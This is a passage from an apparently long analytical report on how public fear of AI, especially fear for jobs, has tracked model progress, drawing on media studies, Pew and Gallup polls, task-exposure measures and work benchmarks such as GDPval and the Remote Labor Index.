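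A few weeks later, in a talk at MIT, Altman suggested that size was becoming less important and said that OpenAI would make its models "better in other ways" (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*). He also compared the attention to parameter counts with the gigahertz race of the 1990s and 2000s, according to VentureBeat. Chip makers in those years advertised clock speed, although a chip with a slower clock could do more work. Altman was partly right, since OpenAI's products improved over the next few years mostly through post-training.

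Some members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act called the letter "unnecessarily alarmist". But in the same statement, which the letter partly inspired, they promised rules for the most general models and asked for a summit between the US president and the president of the European Commission.

### Job forecasts and the alarms of 2026

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He named technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk, but gave his forecast without saying how large a model would have to be. At the time, the best models could complete software tasks of about an hour with a 50% success rate.

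Other outlets repeated the forecast within a day or so but left out some of the uncertainty. Morris (2025), writing in Fortune, summarised it as unemployment of up to 20%, which keeps only the top of Amodei's range. Morris began by telling readers that, according to Amodei, their fears about AI taking jobs were "absolutely correct", although Amodei had given Axios a forecast of what could happen.

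By 2026 Anthropic was publicly giving two different accounts of AI's effects. Amodei, its chief executive, continued to warn of great disruption, and *The Adolescence of Technology* extended the concern to the survival of humanity. In July the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in a long essay on X that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) presented the essay as a rebuttal of Amodei, though his forecast runs to 2030 and unemployment figures from 2026 alone can't disprove it.

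That autumn, the alarms were about ability. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, which gave people a new way to see a model's power through a list of problems that human experts had failed to solve. This bears most directly on the fear that humans will lose their standing as the most able minds. In November, Pachocki's record of log-perplexity and the proposal to cap it brought a technical number back into the public debate, six years after GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Log-perplexity is a better guide to ability than parameter count, but it is much harder to picture.

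### The tone of headlines and posts

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, measured how ChatGPT's release changed headlines about AI. They collected 1,682 headlines published in five national and five regional newspapers in the United States and Europe during the six months before the release and the six months after. They scored each headline on an index of AI anxiety that combines nine features. A headline scores higher if AI is the grammatical subject, if the verb normally describes a human action, if it refers to the future, or if it mentions a danger such as humans becoming obsolete. It scores lower if it names particular people or places.

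| Newspapers | Headlines after the release, as a multiple of those before | Change in the anxiety index |
|---|---|---|
| National | 5.4 | −6.8% |
| Regional | 4.7 | +61.4% |
| All ten | 5.2 | +10.6% |

The typical national headline became slightly calmer, but national papers printed more than five times as many headlines about AI. Multiplying the two figures suggests that their readers saw about five times as much anxious language. Sanguinetti and Palomo think regional papers did worse because several had hardly covered AI before and took up the subject suddenly. The Münchner Merkur, for instance, printed almost 38 times as many AI headlines as before.

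The index began to fall in both groups in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released and the open letter was published. It should have risen if more capable models automatically produced more anxious headlines. But the data end two months later, and the index partly measures style, so a cheerful headline about what AI will do for "you" can score higher than a sober one about layoffs at a named company. By a separate measure of sentiment, negative headlines became more common after ChatGPT's release, though positive ones still outnumbered them.

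A longer study also finds no simple link with new models. Paluch (2026), in *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, used software to score the emotional tone of 14,752 US articles. Tone became slightly more negative over the seven years, while language about AI's future became more hopeful. Paluch compared the months before and after the releases of GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT and found a significant fall in tone only after GPT-3. Few people could use GPT-3 at the time, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, so the pandemic may explain some of the fall. The study includes only articles with the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it may miss many that said only "ChatGPT".

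People who posted about the new tools on social media were mostly pleased with them. In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) analysed about 3 million English posts from January 2019 to March 2023. They inferred users' occupations from their profiles and compared the tone of each occupation's posts about AI tools with that of its ordinary posts. Most occupations were more positive than usual. Illustrators were by far the most negative, mainly because companies had trained image generators on their work without asking.

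People in occupations more exposed to AI tended to be more positive about it. The correlation was 0.71 on one measure of exposure, but it fell to 0.47 and was no longer statistically significant when illustrators were excluded. On another measure, it was weak even with illustrators included. Miyazaki and colleagues suggest that people in exposed occupations may adapt to new technology more easily. People who enjoy a new tool are also more likely to post about it, and a positive post about a chatbot doesn't show whether its writer expects to keep their job.

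The best evidence on how people react to a new model comes from *Last Week with ChatGPT* (Tian, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which compared posts about ChatGPT on the Chinese social network Weibo before and after the release of GPT-4.

| Subject of the posts | Positive before | Positive after | Negative before | Negative after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education in general | 2.3% | 4.4% | 15.0% | 12.2% |
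| Exams and cheating | 2.1% | 5.9% | 41.9% | 23.7% |

Attitudes to ChatGPT in education improved after the more capable GPT-4 arrived, although some users still feared that it would replace teachers. Posts about AI in general became less neutral, which Tian and colleagues attribute to people learning enough to take a side. They cannot separate the effect of GPT-4 from other changes over the same months, when schools were introducing tools to detect cheating and users were getting used to chatbots.

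### Whether the warnings are advertising

A company that calls its model dangerous is also telling people that the model is powerful. OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement combined the two messages, ending its discussion of malicious uses and release strategy with a note that the company was hiring. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs may frighten graduates, but employers can read it as news that Anthropic will soon sell something cheaper than junior staff. SiliconANGLE's *AI set to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years* (2025) notes the irony that Amodei is helping to build the technology he warns about.

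Some critics think such warnings do harm. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who consider promises of an AI utopia and predictions of an AI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". Gebru and Torres think both draw money into building ever more general systems, and that the predictions of apocalypse also distract the public from harm companies are already doing. Sanguinetti and Palomo also cite earlier research that found many journalists repeat the industry's account of AI uncritically. The coverage of Amodei's forecast is consistent with this, since several outlets retold a single interview.

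Amodei's own explanation, quoted in Quartz, is that the makers of the technology "have a duty to be honest about what's coming". His record gives this some support. In 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, he and six others wrote the GPT-2 announcement, so he was warning about language models before he had his own company's models to sell. Companies have also passed up chances to look more powerful. Altman denied the rumour of 100 trillion parameters rather than let it spread, though he also had another reason to deny it, since customers expecting such a model would have been disappointed by the real one. A company that only wanted to frighten people would also be unlikely to welcome an essay like McCrory's.

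Warnings can also hurt those who issue them. Holding back GPT-2 kept developers from using OpenAI's best work for months. The pause letter encouraged European lawmakers to regulate the most general models, and Meyer reported that the draft law would make companies disclose copyrighted training material and hold them liable for misuse. Such harm is only moderate evidence that the warnings are sincere, because a rich company can bear the cost of regulation more easily than a small competitor and might even gain from it.

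The strongest evidence that the fear is more than advertising is that people with no commercial interest in AI share it. The pause letter collected 31,810 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*. Some signatories had commercial interests. Elon Musk had reportedly founded an AI company and bought thousands of processors by mid-April, within a month of calling for a pause. But the list also included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also signed, though he had spent years arguing that language models were less capable than their makers claimed.

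## What surveys show about fear as models improved

The number of people who signed the pause letter is a poor guide to how many others share their fears, because the signers selected themselves. Surveys of representative samples are a better guide, and a few pollsters have repeated the same questions since before ChatGPT. In the United States, general concern about AI jumped between December 2022 and August 2023, then stayed level for three years while models became far more capable. Fear for jobs rose again in 2026. Americans' fear of AI has therefore not risen steadily as models improved.

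### Polls beside model releases

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the answers since 2021 and includes a newer question about whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years.

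Gallup asks U.S. workers whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete. *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* reports that between 13% and 17% did from 2017 to 2021, and 22% did in 2023. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports 27% in 2026, up seven points from a year before.

The table lists these polls alongside some of OpenAI's models. Log-perplexity is measured on OpenAI's own code (lower is better), and the time horizons come from METR.

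| Year | OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Other measures of progress | Pew: more concerned than excited | Pew: fewer jobs | Gallup: job may become obsolete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-3 (from 2020) | – | 43.9% on MMLU | 37% (November) | – | 15% |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5, used in ChatGPT | 0.99 | – | 38% (December) | – | – |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.91 | 86.4% on MMLU | 52% (August) | – | 22% |
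| 2024 | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 on Anthropic's capability index | 51% (August) | 64% | – |
| 2025 | o3 | 0.902 | 149 on the same index; best time horizon about 1 hour in March | 50% (June) | – | 20% |
| 2026 | Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | Best time horizon up to 27 hours in November | 52% (June) | 71% | 27% |

Almost all of the rise in general concern about AI in Pew's surveys happened between two polls less than eight months apart. At the time of the first, in December 2022, ChatGPT had been out for about two weeks, and concern was hardly higher than a year earlier. Over the next few months, OpenAI released GPT-4, the pause letter was published, news coverage of AI grew sharply, and millions more people started using ChatGPT. Any of these could have caused the rise.

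Since then the share has stayed between 50% and 52%, and the latest poll has a margin of error of 1.8 points. Over the same three years, models went from failing most tasks that take a skilled person an hour to completing about half of those that take more than a day. But Pew's question may not capture some growth in fear, because a person who was mildly worried in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times.

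Pew also changed its wording. In 2021 it described AI to respondents as programs that learn tasks people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. It later dropped the description, so the 2021 figure is not strictly comparable with the rest. This does not affect the jump between December 2022 and August 2023, because Pew used the same wording in both surveys.

Fear for jobs is harder to track because Pew has asked about it only twice in this series. Gallup has asked more often but surveyed fewer people. Its 2026 poll covered 1,200 adults, according to *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. If 600 of them had jobs, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to five points between two such polls. The seven-point rise since 2025 is larger than that, but the five-point rise since 2023 is right at that limit.

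The apparent match between Gallup's figures and log-perplexity is probably a coincidence. Both hardly moved between 2023 and 2025 and changed sharply in 2026, but with only three readings after ChatGPT, almost any two series that pause and then move will seem to match. Gallup also finished its interviews before OpenAI published its best-known mathematical results in September and October 2026 and the log-perplexity scores in November, so the workers could not have been responding to either. Models also improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025 in ways that log-perplexity does not measure.

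The Pew and Gallup questions about jobs differ too much for their percentages to be compared. Pew asks about the whole country over 20 years, while Gallup asks people about their own jobs in the near future. Someone can expect AI to destroy millions of jobs by 2046 and still feel safe at work this year. Gallup also asks about "technology", so its results include warehouse workers who fear robots as well as translators who fear chatbots.

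### A fear that fell and came back

In a separate survey with Bentley University, Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought so in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The share fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025 even though reasoning models arrived in that period, which suggests that more capable models do not automatically cause more fear.

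In the same survey, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years was 75% in 2023 and 2024, 73% in 2025 and 79% in 2026. Most Americans already expected job losses before models that can do a day's work existed, which leaves little room for the figure to rise.

Trust in business followed a similar course. In 2026, 27% of Americans trusted companies at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. People may fear for their jobs because of how employers might use AI, and they may lose trust in employers without changing their opinion of the AI itself.

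### Graduates first, then the young

The rise in Gallup's figure between 2021 and 2023 came almost entirely from college graduates. The share of graduates who worried that technology would make their job obsolete rose from 8% to 20%, while the share among other workers stayed at about 24%. Judging by the overall figures, graduates made up about half of the workers polled, so their 12-point rise accounts for about six of the seven points overall.

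This fits what was new about ChatGPT. Earlier worries about automation concerned robots in warehouses and on assembly lines, which graduates had little reason to fear. A program that writes reports and computer code can do more of the work of a lawyer or a programmer. This is some of the best evidence that workers respond to what machines can do, because a general panic about AI should have frightened people without degrees as well. But graduates may simply have read more of the news about ChatGPT.

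The pattern had changed by 2026, when worry had increased among workers both with and without degrees, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian report on Gallup's latest poll. Workers' answers now differed more by age. Among respondents aged 18 to 44, 34% feared their job would become obsolete, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over.

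General concern in Pew's surveys has stayed level since 2023, but McClain and Park's breakdown by age shows two large shifts in opposite directions.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

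Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. By 2026, it had risen another 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The older group went from being 17 points more concerned than the younger group to 8 points less concerned. Some people moved into an older age group during those three years, but that cannot explain a change this large.

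The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 rose from 69% to 72%. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. The trend may extend beyond the United States. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the European Commission has found the same fear among younger workers.

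Expecting job losses is different from being worried about AI. People in late middle age became slightly more likely to expect fewer jobs, while their general concern about AI fell. This may be partly because many of them will retire well before the end of the 20-year period Pew asked about.

### Switzerland, Latin America and the 37-country poll

The 2023 jump also occurred outside the United States. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and about 1,500 more in summer 2023. They defined AI for every respondent so that the arrival of ChatGPT would not change how people understood the term, and they excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

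Respondents considered seven situations in which an organisation might use AI to make a decision. The share who found this "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans to decide alone rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations. Differences by education, gender and language region also widened.

Someone may object to an automated medical decision because a computer cannot be held responsible for it, without fearing for their own job. The Swiss answers concern whether people want a human to keep making the decision, so of the four kinds of replacement, they are most relevant to the loss of a role. The study compares the public before and after the boom, so it cannot show which part of the boom changed people's minds.

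In Latin America, recorded fear of losing jobs to robots peaked before large language models were well known. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed answers from 48,403 people in 16 countries, collected in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2023. In 2018, the year before GPT-2 was released, about 84% agreed or strongly agreed that robots could take a job in their family. In most countries, fear dipped in 2020, when GPT-3 was released, and rose modestly in 2023.

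The pollster changed the question every time, however:

| Year | What people had to agree or disagree with |
|---|---|
| 2017 | AI and robots will destroy more jobs than they create |
| 2018 | Robots could take my job or a family member's |
| 2020 | Robots will take away my workplace within 10 years |
| 2023 | Robots will take my job within 10 years |

The 2018 statement is easier to agree with than the later ones because it covers the respondent's whole family and sets no deadline. If each worker in a family of three had a 40% chance of expecting to lose a job to a robot, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them did would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A change in wording could therefore produce most of the peak without any change in fear. Cremaschi and colleagues treat the questions as equivalent in their statistical model but acknowledge that the wording may explain part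 of the dip. The comparison between 2020 and 2023 is the most reliable because those two questions are nearly the same. It shows a small rise over the period in which ChatGPT appeared.

Pew's largest poll on the subject covered 37 countries in 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about both jobs and economic inequality, with concern more widespread in high-income countries. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), the median share who expected fewer jobs was 46%, against 9% who expected more. The share expecting fewer jobs was highest in South Korea and Australia, at 76%, followed by the United States at 71%. In Nigeria, 26% expected fewer jobs and 27% expected more.

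Part of the difference between countries comes from how many people were unsure. The median share was 25%, compared with 14% in the United States. Among people who gave an opinion, about two thirds in a typical country expected fewer jobs, compared with more than four fifths of Americans, a smaller gap than among all respondents. In many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to predict job losses, largely because poorer people were more often unsure.

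The United States is the only one of the 37 countries where Pew had asked about jobs before, so the poll cannot show whether the fear is growing elsewhere. On general concern, Pew Research Center (2025) found that a median of 34% across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI, and a year later the median across the 37 countries was 37%. Because the two lists of countries differ, the three-point difference is not evidence of a trend.

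### Jobs before rogue machines

In an Anthropic survey of about 52,000 Americans, job loss was the most common concern about AI, at 64%. The least common was AI going rogue, at 27%, although it is the concern closest to the displacement of humanity and the one that worries some AI developers most.

How much fear surveys find depends on how the question is asked. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Eight in ten adults wanted the government to give priority to protecting US workers and to keeping AI under human control. People can want control over AI without being very worried about a machine uprising.

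Some of the recent hostility to AI has little to do with replacement. Pew polled 5,273 adults in October 2026, a week after OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical results. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports sharp rises in the shares who expect AI to harm the environment and school education, with young adults driving both. More people also worried that AI was moving too fast. A poll that asks only about "concern" counts a student who dislikes AI because of the electricity data centres use together with a translator who has lost her clients.

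### Ability, personal use, news, layoffs and politics

Few people read benchmark results, so the growing ability of models can cause fear only by changing what people believe about them. The Bentley-Gallup survey measured those beliefs in 2023 and 2026. The share of Americans who said AI performs worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now thought AI was about as good as a person, not better. Opinion about hiring recommendations did not change.

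These changes are small, given that models went from passing exams to proving open conjectures in those three years. The largest was for driving, which depends mostly on other kinds of AI. Americans still judged AI worse than people at every task that Gallup asked about in both years, even as 79% expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Both beliefs can be true, since an employer may prefer a slightly worse program that costs a hundredth as much. But together they suggest that most people's fear does not depend on believing that machines have overtaken them. Gallup did not ask these questions in 2025, so we cannot tell whether beliefs about AI's ability changed at the same time as fear for jobs.

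Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of US adults now use chatbots, a substantial increase, but that views of AI lean negative even among the young. Using the tools is therefore not enough to stop people worrying. Most adults under 30 use chatbots, and they are as likely to say that these tools hurt their creativity as that they help it. In the classroom pilot with 20 students, using ChatGPT was associated with less fear, but those students also had a lesson about its limits. Someone who uses it to finish an afternoon's work in ten minutes may react differently. Use also cannot explain by itself why people aged 50 to 64 became less concerned, unless it reassures them while making younger people more worried.

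In 2023, fear rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, which suggests a cause that reached everyone at about the same time. News coverage could do that more easily than a program most people had not yet tried. The share of Swiss news stories that mentioned AI tripled during the boom, and US coverage also multiplied after ChatGPT's release. However, AI's abilities, use and news coverage all grew together that year, and newspapers were writing about ChatGPT because it could do new things, so news may have spread the fear without being its original cause.

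Layoffs can be expected to frighten even people who never read about AI, but so far few workers have lost a job and blamed AI for it. Revell (2026), in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, cites Gallup data in which only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason. This probably understates the true share, since many others mentioned restructuring or the elimination of their role, and managers can do either because of AI without telling staff. Workers can also worry about future cuts. TechSpot mentions a survey by the consulting firm Mercer in which 99% of executives expected AI to lead to job cuts within two years.

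Fear of technology was the only worry about work in Gallup's surveys to reach a clear new high. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of workers who feared losing benefits rose from 31% to 33%, and the share who feared a layoff rose from 20% to 24%. Worry about shorter hours rose from 19% to 21%, while worry about lower wages fell from 24% to 21%. If workers had only become gloomier about the economy, all these worries should have grown. More workers also fear that technology will make their jobs obsolete than fear a layoff. Some of them may expect their employer to move them to other work if their current role disappears.

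The layoffs explanation works better if it is about people who never get hired. Young adults are looking for their first serious jobs, so they would notice a shortage of openings long before a manager with 25 years of service. That would explain the ages of those who became more worried after 2024. The models' ability and news coverage don't easily explain this, because everyone had access to the same models and headlines. Polls cannot show whether there is a shortage or whether AI caused it.

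From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025 the difference had disappeared, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to the Pew analysis *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). The national figure hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so concern must have fallen among Republicans and risen among Democrats. A Republican president had taken office in January 2025 and some of the largest AI companies had courted him, which may have reassured Republicans and alarmed Democrats.

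Partisanship explains less of the negative turn in 2026. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, Republicans trusted companies' use of AI more than other groups did, but their trust fell the most, from 41% to 35%. If hostility to a Republican government's allies had caused the turn, Democrats' trust should have fallen most. Neither party's leaders have made fear of AI a fixed part of the party's identity, as they have with positions on guns and abortion, so opinion may still shift quickly.

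### Experiments that could separate the causes

An experiment can separate these causes because researchers randomly assign what each participant learns. In their robot study, Złotowski and colleagues varied how independent the robots seemed, but they did not tell participants how fast AI was improving.

To test the effect of progress, researchers could assign workers at random to four groups:

| | No news about layoffs | News about layoffs |
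|---|---|---|
| No information about progress | Group A: an unrelated article | Group B: stories about firms that cut staff and named AI as the reason |
| Information about progress | Group C: examples of what models could do in early 2025 and can do now | Group D: both |

Comparing fear in groups C and A would measure the effect of learning about ability, and comparing B and A would measure the effect of news about layoffs. If D differed from A by more than those two effects combined, progress would be more frightening when people can see employers acting on it. To study personal use, the researchers could also give a random half of each group a subscription to a leading model and ask them to try it on their own work for a month.

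Researchers would have to ask participants how well AI can do their job, both before and after giving them the information. If group C became no more afraid and its members' opinion of AI's ability had not changed either, the experiment would have failed to convey the information and could not show whether AI's ability causes fear. If they rated AI much higher but felt no more afraid, that would be evidence against the idea that ability causes fear. Separate questions about losing a job, a role, human standing and human control would show which fears change.

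Such a study would need about 1,300 workers in each group, more than Gallup's entire poll, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 27% to 32%, which is as large as the increase in Gallup's figure since 2023. The researchers should also repeat the questions some weeks later, because a reaction to an article may fade by the next day, and participants who guess the purpose of a study sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want.

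An experiment in 2026 could not explain what happened in 2023, when people knew much less about AI. The most useful data on that period would come from polling the same people at short intervals. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so it could compare those who began to use chatbots between two polls with those who did not, although people who choose to try a chatbot may differ in other ways. Frequent polls would also show whether fear changed when news about a model spread before the public could use it. The rumour about GPT-4's size spread for months before anyone outside OpenAI and its partners could use the model. News alone could have caused a rise in fear during those months, whereas a rise only after GPT-4's release in March 2023 would strengthen the case that the model's abilities caused it.

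## Whether capable models replace workers

Workers who fear for their jobs are making a forecast about employers as well as about machines. Four things have to happen before a capable model reduces the number of people in a line of work:

1. The model can do a task that employers pay people to do.
2. It does the task reliably and more cheaply than a person, counting the cost of checking its work.
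3. An employer reorganises the job around the model.
4. Employers as a group need fewer people for that work.

The evidence is strongest on what models can do, weaker on how employers use them, and weakest on whether they replace workers. Models can do much office work, but they still fail often enough that someone has to check it. Many employers have adopted them, but so far the models have mostly changed what staff do. The clearest drop in employment is among young workers in certain occupations, and economists disagree about how much of it AI caused.

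### What exposure measures

The best-known estimates of how much work language models could affect come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from a US database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and GPT-4 then sorted the tasks into three groups. A task is directly exposed if a model like those behind ChatGPT could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. It is indirectly exposed if that would take additional software built on the model. All other tasks are unexposed. The main score for an occupation is

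exposure = share of tasks directly exposed + ½ × share indirectly exposed

If 4 of an occupation's 20 tasks are directly exposed and 8 are indirectly exposed, its exposure is 20% + ½ × 40%, or 40%.

On this measure, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on how raters counted software that mostly did not exist yet. When the human raters left it out, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed, and when they counted it in full, 49% did.

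High exposure does not imply job loss, because a task counts as exposed if a model would let a worker finish it in half the time. A solicitor who drafts contracts twice as fast might take on more clients, or her firm might let a colleague go. Eloundou and colleagues say explicitly that their measure does not distinguish between these outcomes. The measure also does not account for how important each task is to the job, which is why barbers were rated as fairly exposed.

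The ratings are also out of date. In 2023, occupations that rely on science and critical thinking seemed less exposed than others, but three years later models were proving open conjectures. Most of the employment studies still use the 2023 ratings. A newer measure, from *Labor market impacts of AI* by the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), combines what models could do in theory with what people use them for.

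### A job of ten tasks

Suppose a firm employs 100 people to write reports. Each report involves ten one-hour tasks, and the firm pays $30 an hour, so a report costs $300. In a 40-hour week the staff produce 400 reports. Then the firm starts using a model for six of the ten tasks, at $2 per task. A report now needs four hours of human work and costs 4 × $30 + 6 × $2 = $132.

If customers still want 400 reports a week, the firm needs 40 people, and 60 jobs disappear. But if the firm passes the saving on, customers may buy more. Economists describe their response by the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity e is the same at every price, then

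people needed = 100 × 0.4 × (300/132)^e

| Elasticity of demand | Reports a week | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 512 | 51 |
| 1 | 909 | 91 |
| 1.12 | 1,003 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 1,370 | 137 |

Employment falls if the elasticity is below about 1.12 and rises if it is above. Tax returns are probably near the top of the table, since a family files one a year whatever it costs. Legal advice may be nearer the bottom, because many people who can't afford a lawyer at $300 would pay $132.

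The example leaves out the effects of competition and the time needed to check the model's work. A firm with few competitors might keep its price at $300, so sales would not grow and the 60 jobs would be lost. A firm can also grow by taking customers from its rivals, which protects its own staff but not jobs across the occupation. And if someone has to spend 20 minutes checking each task the model does, a report takes six hours of human work, and the firm needs 60 people to produce the original 400 reports.

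The sales growth needed to keep everyone employed also rises as models improve. With six tasks automated, sales have to reach 2.5 times their original level. With nine automated, they have to reach ten times that level. With all ten automated and no checking, no amount of demand would keep anyone in the job. The argument that cheaper output protects workers therefore depends on the job still including something only people do.

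### Tests on paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests models on work that professionals are paid to do. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. A typical task takes an expert seven hours and produces something a client or manager could use, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. On 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

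That was in 2025, and later models will probably do better. The tasks are easier than real work in one respect, because the instructions contain everything the model needs to know. In an office, finding out what a client wants is often a large part of the job, and the models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. The benchmark also leaves out work that requires talking to colleagues or using a company's own software. The grading is partly subjective, since two human experts agreed only 71% of the time.

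The Remote Labor Index tests AI on jobs that freelancers had already done. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, which were worth over $140,000 in total and took more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours each on average. They include architecture, video animation, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The scores below, reported by The Decoder, are the share of projects on which the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's.

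| System | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Best system at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 16.1% |

Fable 5 succeeded on about 39 of the 240 projects, compared with 6 for the best system nine months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July. The scores are much lower than GDPval's, probably because the projects are longer and many involve video or three-dimensional models rather than text.

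A model that usually fails can still be worth using. Suppose a professional tries the model first, spends c hours checking the result, and does the whole job herself if it isn't good enough. If the job takes her H hours and the model succeeds with probability p, she can expect to spend

c + (1 − p) × H

hours, which saves time only if p is greater than c/H. For a GDPval task of seven hours, with an hour for checking and a success rate of 47.6%, the expected time is 4.7 hours, a saving of a third. For a 25-hour freelance project with two hours of checking, the model has to succeed more than 8% of the time. At the 2.5% success rate of October 2025, trying the AI first would have wasted more than an hour per project on average. At 16.1%, it saves about two. The calculation is rough, because it assumes that she spots every failure and can reuse nothing from a failed attempt, but it shows how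 a fairly small improvement can suddenly make a model worth paying for.

Models are also getting faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. An employer could not let a system update customer records unsupervised if it fails more than a quarter of such tasks, but might well ask one clerk to supervise several copies of it.

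### How employers change jobs

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. Most of their employers had introduced some chatbot initiative. Where an employer encouraged chatbot use, provided its own chatbot and trained staff, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day.

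About 85% of users reported spending the time they saved on other parts of their job. Some took on tasks that had not existed before, such as reviewing a chatbot's output or writing rules for its use. About 17% of users reported such tasks at workplaces with an active initiative, compared with 8% at other workplaces. In the ten-task example, this would mean filling the six free hours with different work instead of dismissing anyone.

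American employers also seem to be changing whom they hire. According to data from the consulting firm PwC, described in Fortune (2026), entry-level jobs still exist but require more advanced skills. PwC's Dan Priest warned against seeing this as a pretext, but agreed that employers had changed what they ask of beginners. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says that human resources executives notice AI mainly when companies merge roles or avoid hiring for jobs with many automatable tasks. Neither change would appear in a count of layoffs.

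Larger changes may take much longer. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers often took years or decades to spread through the economy because rules, habits and procedures also had to change.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI has already reduced employment comes from the records of ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms until June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, and compared how employment had changed in each group since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

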